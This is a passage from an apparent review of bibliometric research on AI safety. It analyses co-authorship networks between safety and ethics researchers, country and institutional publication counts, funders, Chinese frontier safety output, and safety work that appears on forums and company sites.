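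A study should then compare safety research with a few specialisms of similar size and growth that nobody calls isolated. If their insularity ratios were about the same, the claim that safety research is unusually isolated would be wrong. If safety authors cited the mainstream at a normal rate but mainstream authors rarely cited them, the problem would be a lack of outside readers. The opposite pattern would support the complaint that safety researchers rediscover known methods. Removing citations to an author's own papers, and then to papers from the author's own organisation, would show how much of the result came from a few large companies citing their own work.

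The researcher would also have to repeat the calculation under more than one definition of safety. Papers on jailbreaking chatbots often cite earlier papers on attacks against image classifiers. Under ETO's definition, those citations stay within safety research, but under Silva's, the earlier papers are about reliability, so citing them counts as evidence that safety researchers read work outside their field.

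## Co-authorship networks of safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among safety and ethics researchers to test whether the two groups work together, even though their papers seldom discuss each other's field in depth. They posted the study in December 2025 and published it in July 2026, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. Their best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations are within safety or within ethics.

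### From papers to a network of authors

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve venues and used a keyword search and a language model to select 6,442 of them, by 20,690 authors. They then dropped everyone with only one paper in the set, which left 4,564 authors. They say the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse, and its measures would have depended on how many one-paper authors each field had.

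The study scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matched. An abstract containing "jailbreaking", "guardrails" and "hate speech" would score two-thirds. A score of 1 made a paper "pure" safety, 0 made it pure ethics, and anything in between made it mixed. The study then combined the scores of each author's papers and labelled authors the same way. The middle row of this table comes from subtracting the study's published totals.

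| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with one paper | 8,401 (52%) | 6,261 (39%) | 1,464 (9%) |
| Authors with two or more | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

Half the authors in the network are labelled mixed. A single ethics keyword in one abstract is enough to give a researcher with twenty safety papers that label, so the more people publish, the more likely they are to receive it, whatever their interests. The keyword lists in Roytburg and Miller's preprint also overlap. "AI transparency" is a safety term and "transparency" an ethics term, so one phrase could match both. A language model had already classified each paper as safety or ethics, but Roytburg and Miller used the keyword score for the labels instead.

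### Homophily, shortest paths and null models

A network of six authors illustrates how the measures work. A, B and C study safety, while D, E and F study ethics. Everyone has written with the other two in their trio, and C has also written with D. This gives seven links: A–B, A–C, B–C, C–D, D–E, D–F and E–F.

Homophily is the fraction of links that join members of the same group. Here it is six out of seven, or 86%.

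The shortest path between two authors is the route with the fewest links. A reaches F in three steps, through C and D. Of the nine pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, one is linked directly, five are within two steps and all nine are within three. C and D are brokers because eight of the nine shortest paths between the groups (89%) pass through at least one of them. The exception is the direct link between C and D.

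Homophily figures are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce, so Roytburg and Miller used two null models. One keeps the links and shuffles the labels. If the three safety and three ethics labels in the toy network were assigned to the six authors at random, average homophily would be 40%, because two of the five other authors would share each author's label. Two of the 20 ways to assign the labels (the original and the one with safety and ethics swapped) give 86% or more. Chance would therefore match the toy result one time in ten, so a network must be much larger than this to show anything.

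Shuffling the labels also tests whether the brokers, C and D, matter because of the divide between the groups. They sit in the narrow middle of the network regardless of who studies what, and 8 of the 15 pairs can connect only through at least one of them. With random labels, they would lie on an average of 53% of the paths between groups. The actual share is 89%, so in this example the brokers do connect two camps.

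The other null model keeps the labels and rewires the links, without changing how many co-authors anyone has. A computer picks two links, such as A–B and E–F, and swaps their ends to make A–E and B–F. After this swap, only four of the seven links (57%) join members of the same group. After many swaps, each author's number of co-authors is all that remains of the original network. If the rewired networks had about the same share of links within groups as the real one, a few authors with many co-authors would be enough to explain that share.

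### What 83.1% means

Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of links involving a safety researcher join two safety researchers, and that 68.2% of those involving an ethics researcher join two ethics researchers. The overall figure, 83.1%, is higher than both because each link between the groups counts against both groups' figures but only once in the total. The link between C and D has the same effect in the toy network. Three of the four links involving a safety author are internal, which gives 75%, and the ethics figure is also 75%, but the overall figure is 86%.

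The published figures fit this explanation exactly. For every link between the groups, 73.5% implies 2.77 safety links and 68.2% implies 2.14 ethics links, so

overall homophily = (2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%.

This allows for only two groups, although half the authors are mixed. Pure safety authors have written only pure safety papers and pure ethics authors only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have shared a paper in this corpus, and a calculation limited to them would have given 100% homophily. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have sorted at least some mixed authors into safety or ethics, perhaps by which side of a cutoff their scores fell on, but they don't explain how. Their statement that four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused" on one field can't be literally true.

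If links formed at random between two groups in the proportions of the pure authors, 55% and 45%, then 0.551² + 0.449² = 50.5% of links would join members of the same group. This figure wouldn't change much if the mixed authors divided in similar proportions. Treating mixed authors as a third group would have lowered it to 38%. The observed homophily is far above chance under both null models, with p-values well below 0.01.

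But a baseline of 50.5% is too low, because the labels depend on the links. Two researchers are linked if they have written a paper together, and that paper's keywords count towards both of their labels. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics, and each researcher had three papers and took the label of the majority. Two co-authors who shared one paper would each have a three-in-four chance of getting its label, so their labels would match 62.5% of the time even if neither preferred to work with their own side. If they shared two of their three papers, their labels would match 75% of the time.

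Neither null model accounts for this, because both break the link between a shared paper and its authors' labels. The real network is therefore compared with one in which sharing a paper doesn't make co-authors' labels more likely to match. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels from them. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered data, so others could run this test.

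The same problem affects their test of what happens without the best-connected authors. Removing the top 400 raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which they take as a sign that the links between the two fields depend on a few people. But the remaining authors tend to have fewer papers, so each shared paper has more influence on their labels, and homophily would rise even if none of the removed authors had connected the fields.

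Their network of papers is better evidence. It links papers that share an author, and each paper's label comes from its own text. Homophily was 71.2%, against roughly 50% by chance. The labels in the table above also point to some specialisation. If authors picked their papers at random from the whole set, about 41% of those with two papers would be pure, and only 19% of those with three. The actual figure for authors with two or more papers is 49%. Researchers do tend to stay on one side, but less strongly than the comparison of 83.1% with 50.5% suggests.

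### Who connects the two fields

The top 1% of authors by number of co-authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite. In the abstract, they report that 5% of papers supply over 85% of the bridging connections, but their results are about authors.

| Share of safety–ethics paths through | Actual network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
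|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

With shuffled labels, the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of the paths, so most of the concentration is unrelated to the divide between safety and ethics. These 46 people would be the main route between almost any two groups in the network, as one would expect of senior researchers with many students and collaborators. The divide adds about five percentage points, which is statistically significant (p < 0.01) but much less than in the toy network, where it raised the brokers' share from 53% to 89%.

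The gap between 58.0% and the 38.3% from rewiring is larger, but it shows only that the network is more centralised than the number of co-authors alone would make it. Research groups could cause that by themselves, since people who write together once often do so again, and rewiring breaks up every such group.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the connections as extremely fragile and say that they collapse much faster than in the null models when the best-connected authors are removed, but their own figures show the smallest decline in the actual network. Removing 200 authors reduced the top 5%'s share of the paths from 88.1% to 50.8% in the actual network, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% with rewired links.

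They stress that the top 1%'s share of paths drops to zero once 100 authors are removed. It also drops to zero in both null models, probably because the program was still counting paths through the original top authors after they had been removed. A falling share means only that the remaining paths go through other people. Counting how many safety–ethics pairs no longer have any path between them would be a better test of fragility.

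### How far apart the groups are

In their preprint, Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors can reach each other within a given number of steps in the co-authorship network.

| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics | Safety–ethics minus average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% | −1.4 points (p < 0.05) |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% | −2.4 points (p < 0.01) |
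| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% | −1.0 point (not significant) |

The study emphasises that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random (p < 0.001).

But ethics researchers connect with one another even less often, at 15.0%. Within five steps, a typical ethics author can reach a larger fraction of safety authors than of fellow ethics authors, which suggests that distance between the fields is not the main obstacle. A simpler explanation is that safety authors have a denser network, which makes them easier to reach from anywhere. Ethics researchers may write in smaller teams, or their collaborators may come from law and sociology and publish outside these twelve venues.

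The 21.5% may also be the wrong comparison. If the groups here are the pure authors in the earlier table, the average over all pairs of them, regardless of side, is about 18.6%. Shuffling the labels among those authors would give the same average, so the higher figure presumably comes from including mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more co-authors. Compared with 18.6%, the shortfall is 1.7 points instead of 4.6.

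The gap also shrinks over longer paths. Safety–ethics pairs are 44% less likely than the within-group average to connect within three steps, 12% less likely within five and 3% less likely within seven. Part of the three-step gap comes from the labels, since a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't be one step apart.

Roytburg and Miller also measured distance by counting frequent collaborators as closer, so two people with four joint papers are a quarter of a step apart. They found that average distances were "superficially similar", but the distribution for safety–ethics pairs was shifted towards longer paths. This measure covers only pairs connected by some path.

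All these distances leave out most of the researchers' work, because the filter discarded 95,887 papers, or 94% of the corpus, as neither safety nor ethics. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher whose only joint paper was on machine translation would have no link in this network, and the study would count them as far apart even if they knew each other well.

### Why the fields might write separately

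Roytburg and Miller acknowledge several limitations. They covered only conference papers since 2020, and excluding arXiv may have hidden the newest trends. Their results may not apply to newcomers because of the two-paper minimum. They also accept that other definitions could give different numbers. Silva's reclassification of their papers moved most of the safety papers out of that class, which suggests that the effect could be large. They add that co-authorship measures social and institutional separation, and that the two fields may still influence each other's ideas.

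They nevertheless think the causes are mainly structural, because the gap persists although the fields have a lot in common. Safety researchers study interpretability and ethics researchers study transparency, and both want to know why an opaque model behaves as it does. Scalable oversight and accountability both concern how people can supervise AI. They argue that the lack of co-authorship despite this overlap must come from separate conferences, funding and university departments.

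Roytburg and Miller also suggest that two disagreements underlie the separation between safety and ethics researchers, though they don't take sides. Some ethics researchers think that a focus on improbable catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers think that ethics researchers' recommendations, such as calls for justice or inclusivity, are too vague to build into a system.

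The network analysis doesn't test any of this. People usually write papers with others who work on the same problem, often in the same building, so almost any two specialisms would show some homophily. The study doesn't compare safety and ethics with other pairs of specialisms. If computer vision and language processing were just as separate, it would be hard to call the gap between safety and ethics a schism. Conferences may also contribute to the gap, because FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers (21%) and their authors may go to different meetings. Researchers could test this by recalculating homophily for NeurIPS papers alone.

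The overlap in subject matter has better support, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found shared concerns in the text of safety and ethics papers. They also distinguish four ways the fields can relate: "radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalized coexistence, and critical bridging". A lack of joint papers is compatible with any of the first three, so hostile groups would look the same in a co-authorship network as groups that divide the work amicably.

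Roytburg and Miller's remedies make more sense if the barriers are institutional. They propose benchmarks that test both resistance to jailbreaking and fairness between groups, and conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. They also want researchers to use interpretability methods in the audits that ethics researchers call for. Requiring co-authors from both sides would lower homophily, but it wouldn't show that they had learned from each other.

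Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field* could add evidence from outside computer science. It sets out a plan to collect AI ethics papers from PhilPapers, JSTOR and arXiv and to build networks of authors, institutions and citations. The researchers intend to use community detection, which finds groups of closely linked authors without any labels. Applying this method to safety and ethics together would avoid the circularity in Roytburg and Miller's labels. If the resulting groups matched the two fields, the case for a divide would be much stronger.

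### Links with mainstream machine learning

Safety research could easily be separate from ethics but not from mainstream machine learning, or the reverse. Nobody seems to have published a study of co-authorship between safety researchers and mainstream machine learning researchers. Azmi and colleagues drew co-authorship maps of the safety papers they found in Scopus, but these maps can't show links to other researchers because they include only safety papers.

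The limited evidence comes from interviews. In Transformer's article on the insularity of AI safety, the independent researcher Alex Altair says that it is much easier to work with people one already knows, because a stranger needs vetting. The article also quotes critics of research on scheming, who wrote that "a small set of overlapping authors" from one tight-knit community had produced most of the papers reporting it. A researcher with a list of the papers could check this claim about co-authorship in an afternoon, but would also need to compare the result with other new topics, since a few overlapping authors write most of the early papers on many of them.

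*Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) compares co-authorship networks for papers on language models with control groups of papers on machine learning and on other subjects, a design that would suit the larger question. It covers institutions and departments instead of individuals, and found that the largest connected part of each network contained 78% and 76% of the links. A similar study of safety would compare safety papers with, for example, computer vision papers from the same conferences.

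The 95,887 papers that Roytburg and Miller set aside contain much of the data needed to show how often safety authors also write ordinary machine-learning papers, and with whom. If most do so regularly, it would be hard to describe them as isolated from the mainstream, even if they rarely write with ethicists.

### Inside the safety community

*What holds AI safety together?* looks at the links within safety research. Its authors, doctoral students in social science, built a network from 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They started from landmark papers, added others from social media, forums and searches for prominent researchers, then checked the list against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in Hendrycks's textbook.

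Papers with many authors can dominate a co-authorship network, since a paper with 100 authors creates 4,950 links. To limit this, the students weighted each link by 1 ÷ √(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. A link from a two-author paper counts as 1, and a link from a ten-author paper counts as one-third.

The students found that over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. They read this as a sign of a closely connected community, but their way of choosing papers makes that result more likely, because searching for more work by prominent researchers brings in papers that share authors with those already on the list.

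They also found that the network depends heavily on people with more than one affiliation, who make up under 10% of authors but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Again, part of this follows from the method. Someone with only one paper in the corpus cannot have different affiliations on different papers, and has a betweenness of zero because all of their co-authors are already linked to one another. The corpus has more than nine distinct authors per paper, so most people probably appear only once, and the comparison is partly between people with several papers and people with one. Comparing only authors with the same number of papers would show how much moving between institutions matters.

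Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers of any institutions, but elite universities ranked higher on a measure of links to other well-linked institutions. The students conclude that the companies are surprisingly insular. They also report an assortativity of 0.087 for the institutional network. Assortativity is 1 if institutions work only with others of the same type and 0 if type makes no difference, so companies, universities and non-profits seem to mix almost as freely as they would by chance. The students compare the field to a trading zone, where different kinds of institution exchange knowledge, money and computing power but remain independent.

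Commenters questioned the choice of papers. One said that MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the papers such programmes list would bring the corpus to 400–500. Fellows may also give their university as their affiliation for work they did elsewhere, which would make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed they needed to check this, and planned to repeat the analysis on a larger and less selective set of papers. They were also considering a comparison with AI capabilities research, which would be close to the missing study of safety and the mainstream.

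*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* gives some support to the finding about companies. It reports "surprisingly little co-authorship" between five leading AI companies and six American universities, but gives no number. It also assigns each author to one institution, so a professor with a part-time job at a company doesn't count as a link between the two. When credit for each paper is divided among its authors, the eleven institutions have the equivalent of 5,105 of the 9,439 generative AI papers. Authors elsewhere have the other 46%, so these institutions collaborate a good deal, but not so much with one another. The authors add that experts constantly move between universities and companies. Such moves carry ideas between the two without producing joint papers.

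Co-authorship networks miss even more of the joint work on the Alignment Forum, because a post with one author adds no links, however many people helped with it in the comments.

### Co-authorship across borders

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined the foreign co-authors of American safety papers. Most of these papers had no foreign co-author, but among those that did, China overtook the United Kingdom as the most common partner in 2017 and remained so through 2022. The study left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it doesn't cover the boom in safety research that followed ChatGPT.

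China has so many AI researchers that it would probably be among the largest partners even if Americans chose co-authors at random, so its lead doesn't show that American safety researchers prefer Chinese colleagues. The pattern also isn't unique to safety. Li and colleagues found in their study of AI subfields that China and the United States were the most common international pairing, at about 12.4%. International collaboration in the subfield they call AI peaked at 36.3% of author pairs between 2015 and 2019.

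These percentages are not directly comparable with those for safety, because Li and colleagues count pairs of authors, while Bucknall and colleagues count papers. If nine Americans write a paper with one colleague in China, 9 of its 45 pairs of authors (20%) cross a border. Bucknall and colleagues would count the same paper as one full collaboration with China, and if it also had a British author, they would count it again for the United Kingdom.

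## Countries, institutions and funders behind safety papers

A database credits a paper to a country by matching each affiliation printed under the authors' names to a directory of institutions and looking up where the institution is. It also needs a rule for papers whose authors work in different countries. A hypothetical paper might list as its authors, in order, a student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two employees of Google DeepMind in London, and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

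| Counting rule | Credit for the invented paper |
|---|---|
| Full counting | One paper each for Tsinghua, Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon |
| Fractional counting | Half a paper for Google DeepMind, a quarter for each university |
| First author only | One paper for Tsinghua |
| Last author only | One paper for Carnegie Mellon |

Full counting gives each co-author's institution credit for the whole paper, so total credit exceeds the number of papers, and institutions with many outside collaborators score higher. Fractional counting removes the duplication but assumes that all authors contributed equally. Researchers who want to know which institution led the work usually look at the order of names. In machine learning, the first author has normally done most of the work and the last author supervised it, so crediting the first author's institution can give a different result from crediting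 the last author's.

### Countries

ETO uses full counting. An article counts for every country where at least one author's organisation is located. These are the seven leading countries for 2019 to 2024, under ETO's broad definition of safety:

| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Articles in the most cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 |
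| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 |

The six-year totals overstate the current American lead because American output grew more slowly than that of any other country in the top ten. Assuming steady growth rates, American researchers published about 3.3 times as many safety articles as Chinese researchers in 2019, but only about 1.2 times as many in 2024. On the same assumption, India's annual output rose from about 65 articles to about 1,000 and had overtaken Germany's and the United Kingdom's by 2024. Most Indian articles are therefore recent, which partly explains why they have so few citations.

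China leads AI research as a whole in both number of publications and share of citations, according to AI News's report on Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The United States leads in safety research, but that finding is based only on articles with English titles and abstracts.

ETO put the American share of safety articles at 40% in its first edition, 30% in its second and 21% in the current one. These drops are probably too large to reflect a real decline alone, because successive editions overlap so much that one new year could hardly lower the share by nine or ten points.

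Missing affiliations probably account for much of the fall. ETO warns that some articles have no information about where the authors work, but these still count towards the world total and so lower every country's share. ETO doesn't report how many there are, but the number seems large, judging by its country table. The ten leading countries have 31,796 credits between them, out of about 56,000 articles, and Japan is tenth with 931. If every article had a known country, the rest would have to come from at least 25 more countries, each publishing as much as Japan, which is hard to believe. If a third of the articles had no recorded country, the American share of the others would be about 32%.

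Comparing the United States with China avoids this problem, as long as both countries lose articles at a similar rate. The United States had 2.5 times China's share in the second edition and has 1.75 times as many articles in the current one. With steady growth, moving the period forward by a year would have lowered the ratio from about 2.15 to 1.75, so roughly half of the fall seems to be a real change. The rest presumably comes from rounding and from ETO's revision of its affiliation records.

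In the current edition, the United States leads China by about the same ratio among highly cited safety articles as among all safety articles. The American share is 21% of all safety articles and 30% of the most cited tenth, while China's is 12% and 16%. About 14% of each country's articles are in the most cited tenth. Both countries' shares are most likely higher there because databases have more complete affiliations for well-known articles. In the second edition, the American shares were 30% and 44%, and ETO concluded that America's advantage held among highly cited articles.

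### Institutions

A BlueDot-funded count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers used a frontier definition and ranked institutions in two ways. Neither ranking resembles ETO's.

| Papers counted | Counting rule | Leading institutions |
|---|---|---|
| ETO: safety articles worldwide, 2019–2024 | Any author | Carnegie Mellon (646), Tsinghua (588), Chinese Academy of Sciences (494) |
| BlueDot-funded count: safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Any author, listed organisations only | Google DeepMind (107), OpenAI (74), Anthropic (51) |
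| The same conference papers | Leading institution, listed organisations only | MATS (48), Mila (46), Google DeepMind (42) |

Under ETO's definition, AI safety research is spread across many organisations. The ten most productive account for at most 8% of the articles, and most of them are large universities that publish a lot of all kinds of AI research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences ranks third only because its many institutes are counted as one organisation.

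ETO's ranking is also unstable. Google came first in the second edition, ahead of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but now appears to be seventh with 363 articles. Google can't have fallen that far in one more year, so the revised affiliation records must explain most of the change. Among highly cited articles, Tsinghua is now first with 145 and Carnegie Mellon second with 126.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among ETO's ten leading companies, but Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is eighth with 93 articles. A broad definition of AI safety helps a manufacturer that needs reliable AI in its products. The ranking also depends on which papers the data include. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports that OpenAlex, one of the sources for ETO's corpus, contained no papers from Anthropic and omitted papers that companies publish only on their own websites.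 ETO also draws on arXiv, but a preprint with no recorded affiliation can't count towards any company's total.

The BlueDot-funded study started with a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and used software to search for their names in each paper's opening pages and acknowledgements. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, a credit or a passing mention, and chose the organisation that had probably led the work. Universities that are not on the list can't appear in the results, even if their staff write many safety papers.

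The rules for choosing a paper's lead organisation also differed between companies and other organisations. A company counted only if its authors led the paper, so one DeepMind co-author among university researchers was not enough. The fellowship programme MATS could count as the host of a paper that mentioned it only in the acknowledgements. The researchers deliberately made the rule more lenient for organisations other than companies, and say this led them to credit Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with some papers its members had only co-authored or mentored. Only six papers separate MATS from Google DeepMind, so applying the same rule to every organisation could easily change their order.

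The difference between the two conference rankings is more informative than the order within either. Google DeepMind had researchers on 107 papers. It led 42 of them, and its staff contributed to the other 65, often as mentors. A funder trying to find out where research projects start would want the count of papers led, while someone asking how widely a company's researchers are involved would want the total.

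### Funders and growth outside the safety organisations

Open Philanthropy was credited in the acknowledgements of 120 conference safety papers, about 5% of those with a retrievable full text. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for work on risks to humanity's future, with ten papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with eight.

These figures don't measure how much money each funder gave. An acknowledgement counts once whether the grant paid for a week of computing or three years of salaries. The figures also miss some support, such as a grant to a fellowship programme whose fellows thank only the programme. And a comparison of philanthropists leaves out government research grants and companies' own budgets, which may pay for much more of the work.

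In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a verified link to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers with retrievable text had one. Papers with a link increased 30-fold, but papers without one increased from 4 to 804. About 85% of the growth came from researchers with no recorded connection to the dedicated safety community.

The 2019 figure is based on only nine papers, but the later data also show a decline. Across all years, about 600 papers had a link. Excluding 2026, roughly 450 of 1,330 did, or a third, which is about twice the 2026 share. The comparison isn't quite even, because the 2026 data don't include NeurIPS.

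The count is a lower bound because the program missed some links. It checked only the first page for affiliations and only the first part of the acknowledgements, and the researchers estimate that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share from 16% to about 17%. Organisations missing from the list are a bigger concern, especially new ones, since their absence would make the recent decline look steeper than it was. But the 2026 share would return to a third only if the program had missed more than half of the papers with a link.

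The finding that most growth came from outside is therefore fairly secure for these conferences, but its meaning is less clear. Some of the new authors may have become worried about advanced AI without joining a safety programme or applying for a grant. Others may have switched from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots. A link also doesn't prove influence, because one co-author with a small grant is enough to connect a paper to a funder whose staff never discussed it.

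### Companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compares five American AI companies with six American universities, using papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Before adjustment, the universities had 795 papers on safety and reliability and the companies had 383. The study then uses fractional counting for both papers and citations, which reduces the sample by about two-fifths.

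After the adjustment, safety papers make up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'. The adjustment seems to have changed these shares little. The study lists 6,104 generative AI papers for the universities and 2,157 for the companies. These totals probably exclude safety papers, because their sum is below the study's overall figure of 9,439 by exactly the number of safety papers. Adding the safety papers back gives unadjusted shares of 15% for the companies and just under 12% for the universities.

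Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities, although only Google DeepMind publishes more safety papers than each of them. The companies are also cited more for generative AI research in general, averaging 78 citations per paper compared with 22 for the universities.

The citation totals depend heavily on a few papers. OpenAI's total for all generative AI research is 17,709, but according to the study, this excludes the final version of a paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. The choice of sources also favours some companies, because the researchers collected papers and research blog posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but not from Meta's. They relied on OpenAlex for the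 universities.

Delaney and Guest, in a study published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted far fewer company papers, finding 80 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They covered fewer companies and a shorter period, and included only technical research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. Their authorship rule was also stricter. A paper counted only if the company had published it on its website or the first author listed the company as an affiliation, so company co-authors were not enough on their own.

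Small errors matter in a collection of this size. An earlier version of Delaney and Guest's study had only 61 papers because a bug in their code excluded relevant arXiv papers. Fixing it increased the total by almost a third. Even then, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post linking to the study, checked the list for a subject they knew and assumed that all the data were fairly noisy.

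Of the 80 papers, 39% were about better ways of using human feedback, 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, 13% about robustness and 11% about safety evaluations. In the BlueDot-funded count, the categories closest to human feedback are alignment training and scalable oversight, which together make up 27% of papers. Companies have a commercial reason to emphasise human feedback, because training on it also makes a chatbot more useful to customers.

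Delaney and Guest used such incentives to predict that companies would continue to neglect three areas of research: safety by design, such as formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways; risks from interactions between AI systems; and "model organisms", meaning models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them. They thought progress in these areas might be slow without outside funding. By 2026 the three main conferences had accepted 45 papers on safety among multiple AI systems but only five on model organisms. Those totals don't test the prediction about companies, because they include papers by authors outside companies and because companies can publish such work elsewhere.

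### Frontier safety research in China

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, collected safety papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It included only frontier research, meaning work on large models or on AI for science, and acknowledged that this would leave out many safety papers about smaller models. It found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the last six months of that period, up from six a month over the previous seven.

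ETO defines the field broadly, and assuming steady growth, its Chinese total implies about 175 articles a month in 2024, roughly twelve times Concordia's count. ETO includes any article with at least one author in China, whereas Concordia required a substantial Chinese contribution, but most of the difference must come from the range of subjects each counts. Concordia's numbers are suited to measuring how much Chinese research concerns dangerous capabilities or loss of control, but would badly understate Chinese work on robust or explainable AI.

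To find the leading groups, Concordia looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, who had probably guided the research. A group qualified if one of its members was among those authors on at least three frontier safety papers. Eleven groups qualified, mostly at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The previous list had 13, but Concordia had since raised the standard for inclusion, so the drop doesn't show that fewer groups were active.

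A research group's nationality can be uncertain. Concordia's list included Microsoft Research Asia, which is part of an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers worked in the United States. A database that classified papers by author location would credit the ByteDance papers to the United States, while one that classified them by company headquarters would credit the ByteDance papers to China and the Microsoft papers to the United States.

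Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced a new edition of the report in July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the new edition counts 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten. If the inclusion rule stayed the same, monthly output had almost quadrupled since early 2024, though conference deadlines can make single months unusually busy. Frontier safety research was also growing quickly at the international conferences, so these counts don't show whether China's share rose.

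No comparable figures exist for who funds Chinese safety research. EconoTimes cites Nick Corvino's claim, made in an essay, that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", but found no data to test it. One estimate puts Chinese charitable donations to scientific research at 14.6 billion yuan in 2023, without separating out AI safety. Concordia's list includes many university groups, which fits Corvino's account, since researchers with few independent funders would need a job at an established institution.

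Chinese companies publish safety papers but seldom publish safety test results for their own models. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among ETO's ten leading companies for safety articles. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including those three, released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested many of the others privately.

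## Research that publication databases miss

No database records private safety test results. Much other safety work is public but appears on forums, company websites and workshop pages that most publication counts leave out. Juric and colleagues listed such work among the gaps in their own count. They added that scattering research across preprints, blogs and comment threads made people more likely to reinvent each other's ideas.

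### Where the work appears

The best-known of these outlets is the Alignment Forum. According to the reference entry *AI Alignment Forum*, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. It launched in beta in July 2018 and opened officially on 29 October with between 50 and 100 members. Its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a journal or a conference, but they thought an online forum could provide faster and more thorough peer review.

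Companies also publish safety research on their own websites. Juric and colleagues, for example, took their division of technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance from a post on DeepMind's safety blog, a kind of source that Scopus and Web of Science don't index. Companies usually publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards, on their websites too. These cards often include tests for dangerous capabilities, so the number of conference papers on that topic (55 from 2019 to 2026) is probably a poor measure of how much testing companies do.

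Workshop papers are easy to miss because many workshops publish no formal proceedings. *An alignment journal: features and policies*, a plan for a new peer-reviewed journal, says workshops sometimes support high-quality alignment research but don't give authors a formal publication that would help their careers. Some authors later submit the same work to a conference, so adding every workshop paper to a count of conference papers would count some research twice.

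Research institutes often publish reports on their own sites. Two of the main attempts to measure safety research appeared this way: Toner and Acharya's at CSET and Delaney and Guest's at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

Even searches that go beyond journals and conferences miss some work. For its 2025 review of technical safety research, Arb Research covered papers and blog posts but left out tweets, Discord chats and privately shared Google documents. The team said the review mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone could already write up as a paper.

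### How many researchers rely on the forum

In 2022, Thibodeau and colleagues asked alignment researchers, "What do you consider your primary platform for communicating your research?" The Alignment Forum seemed to be the main platform for roughly half of those who answered.

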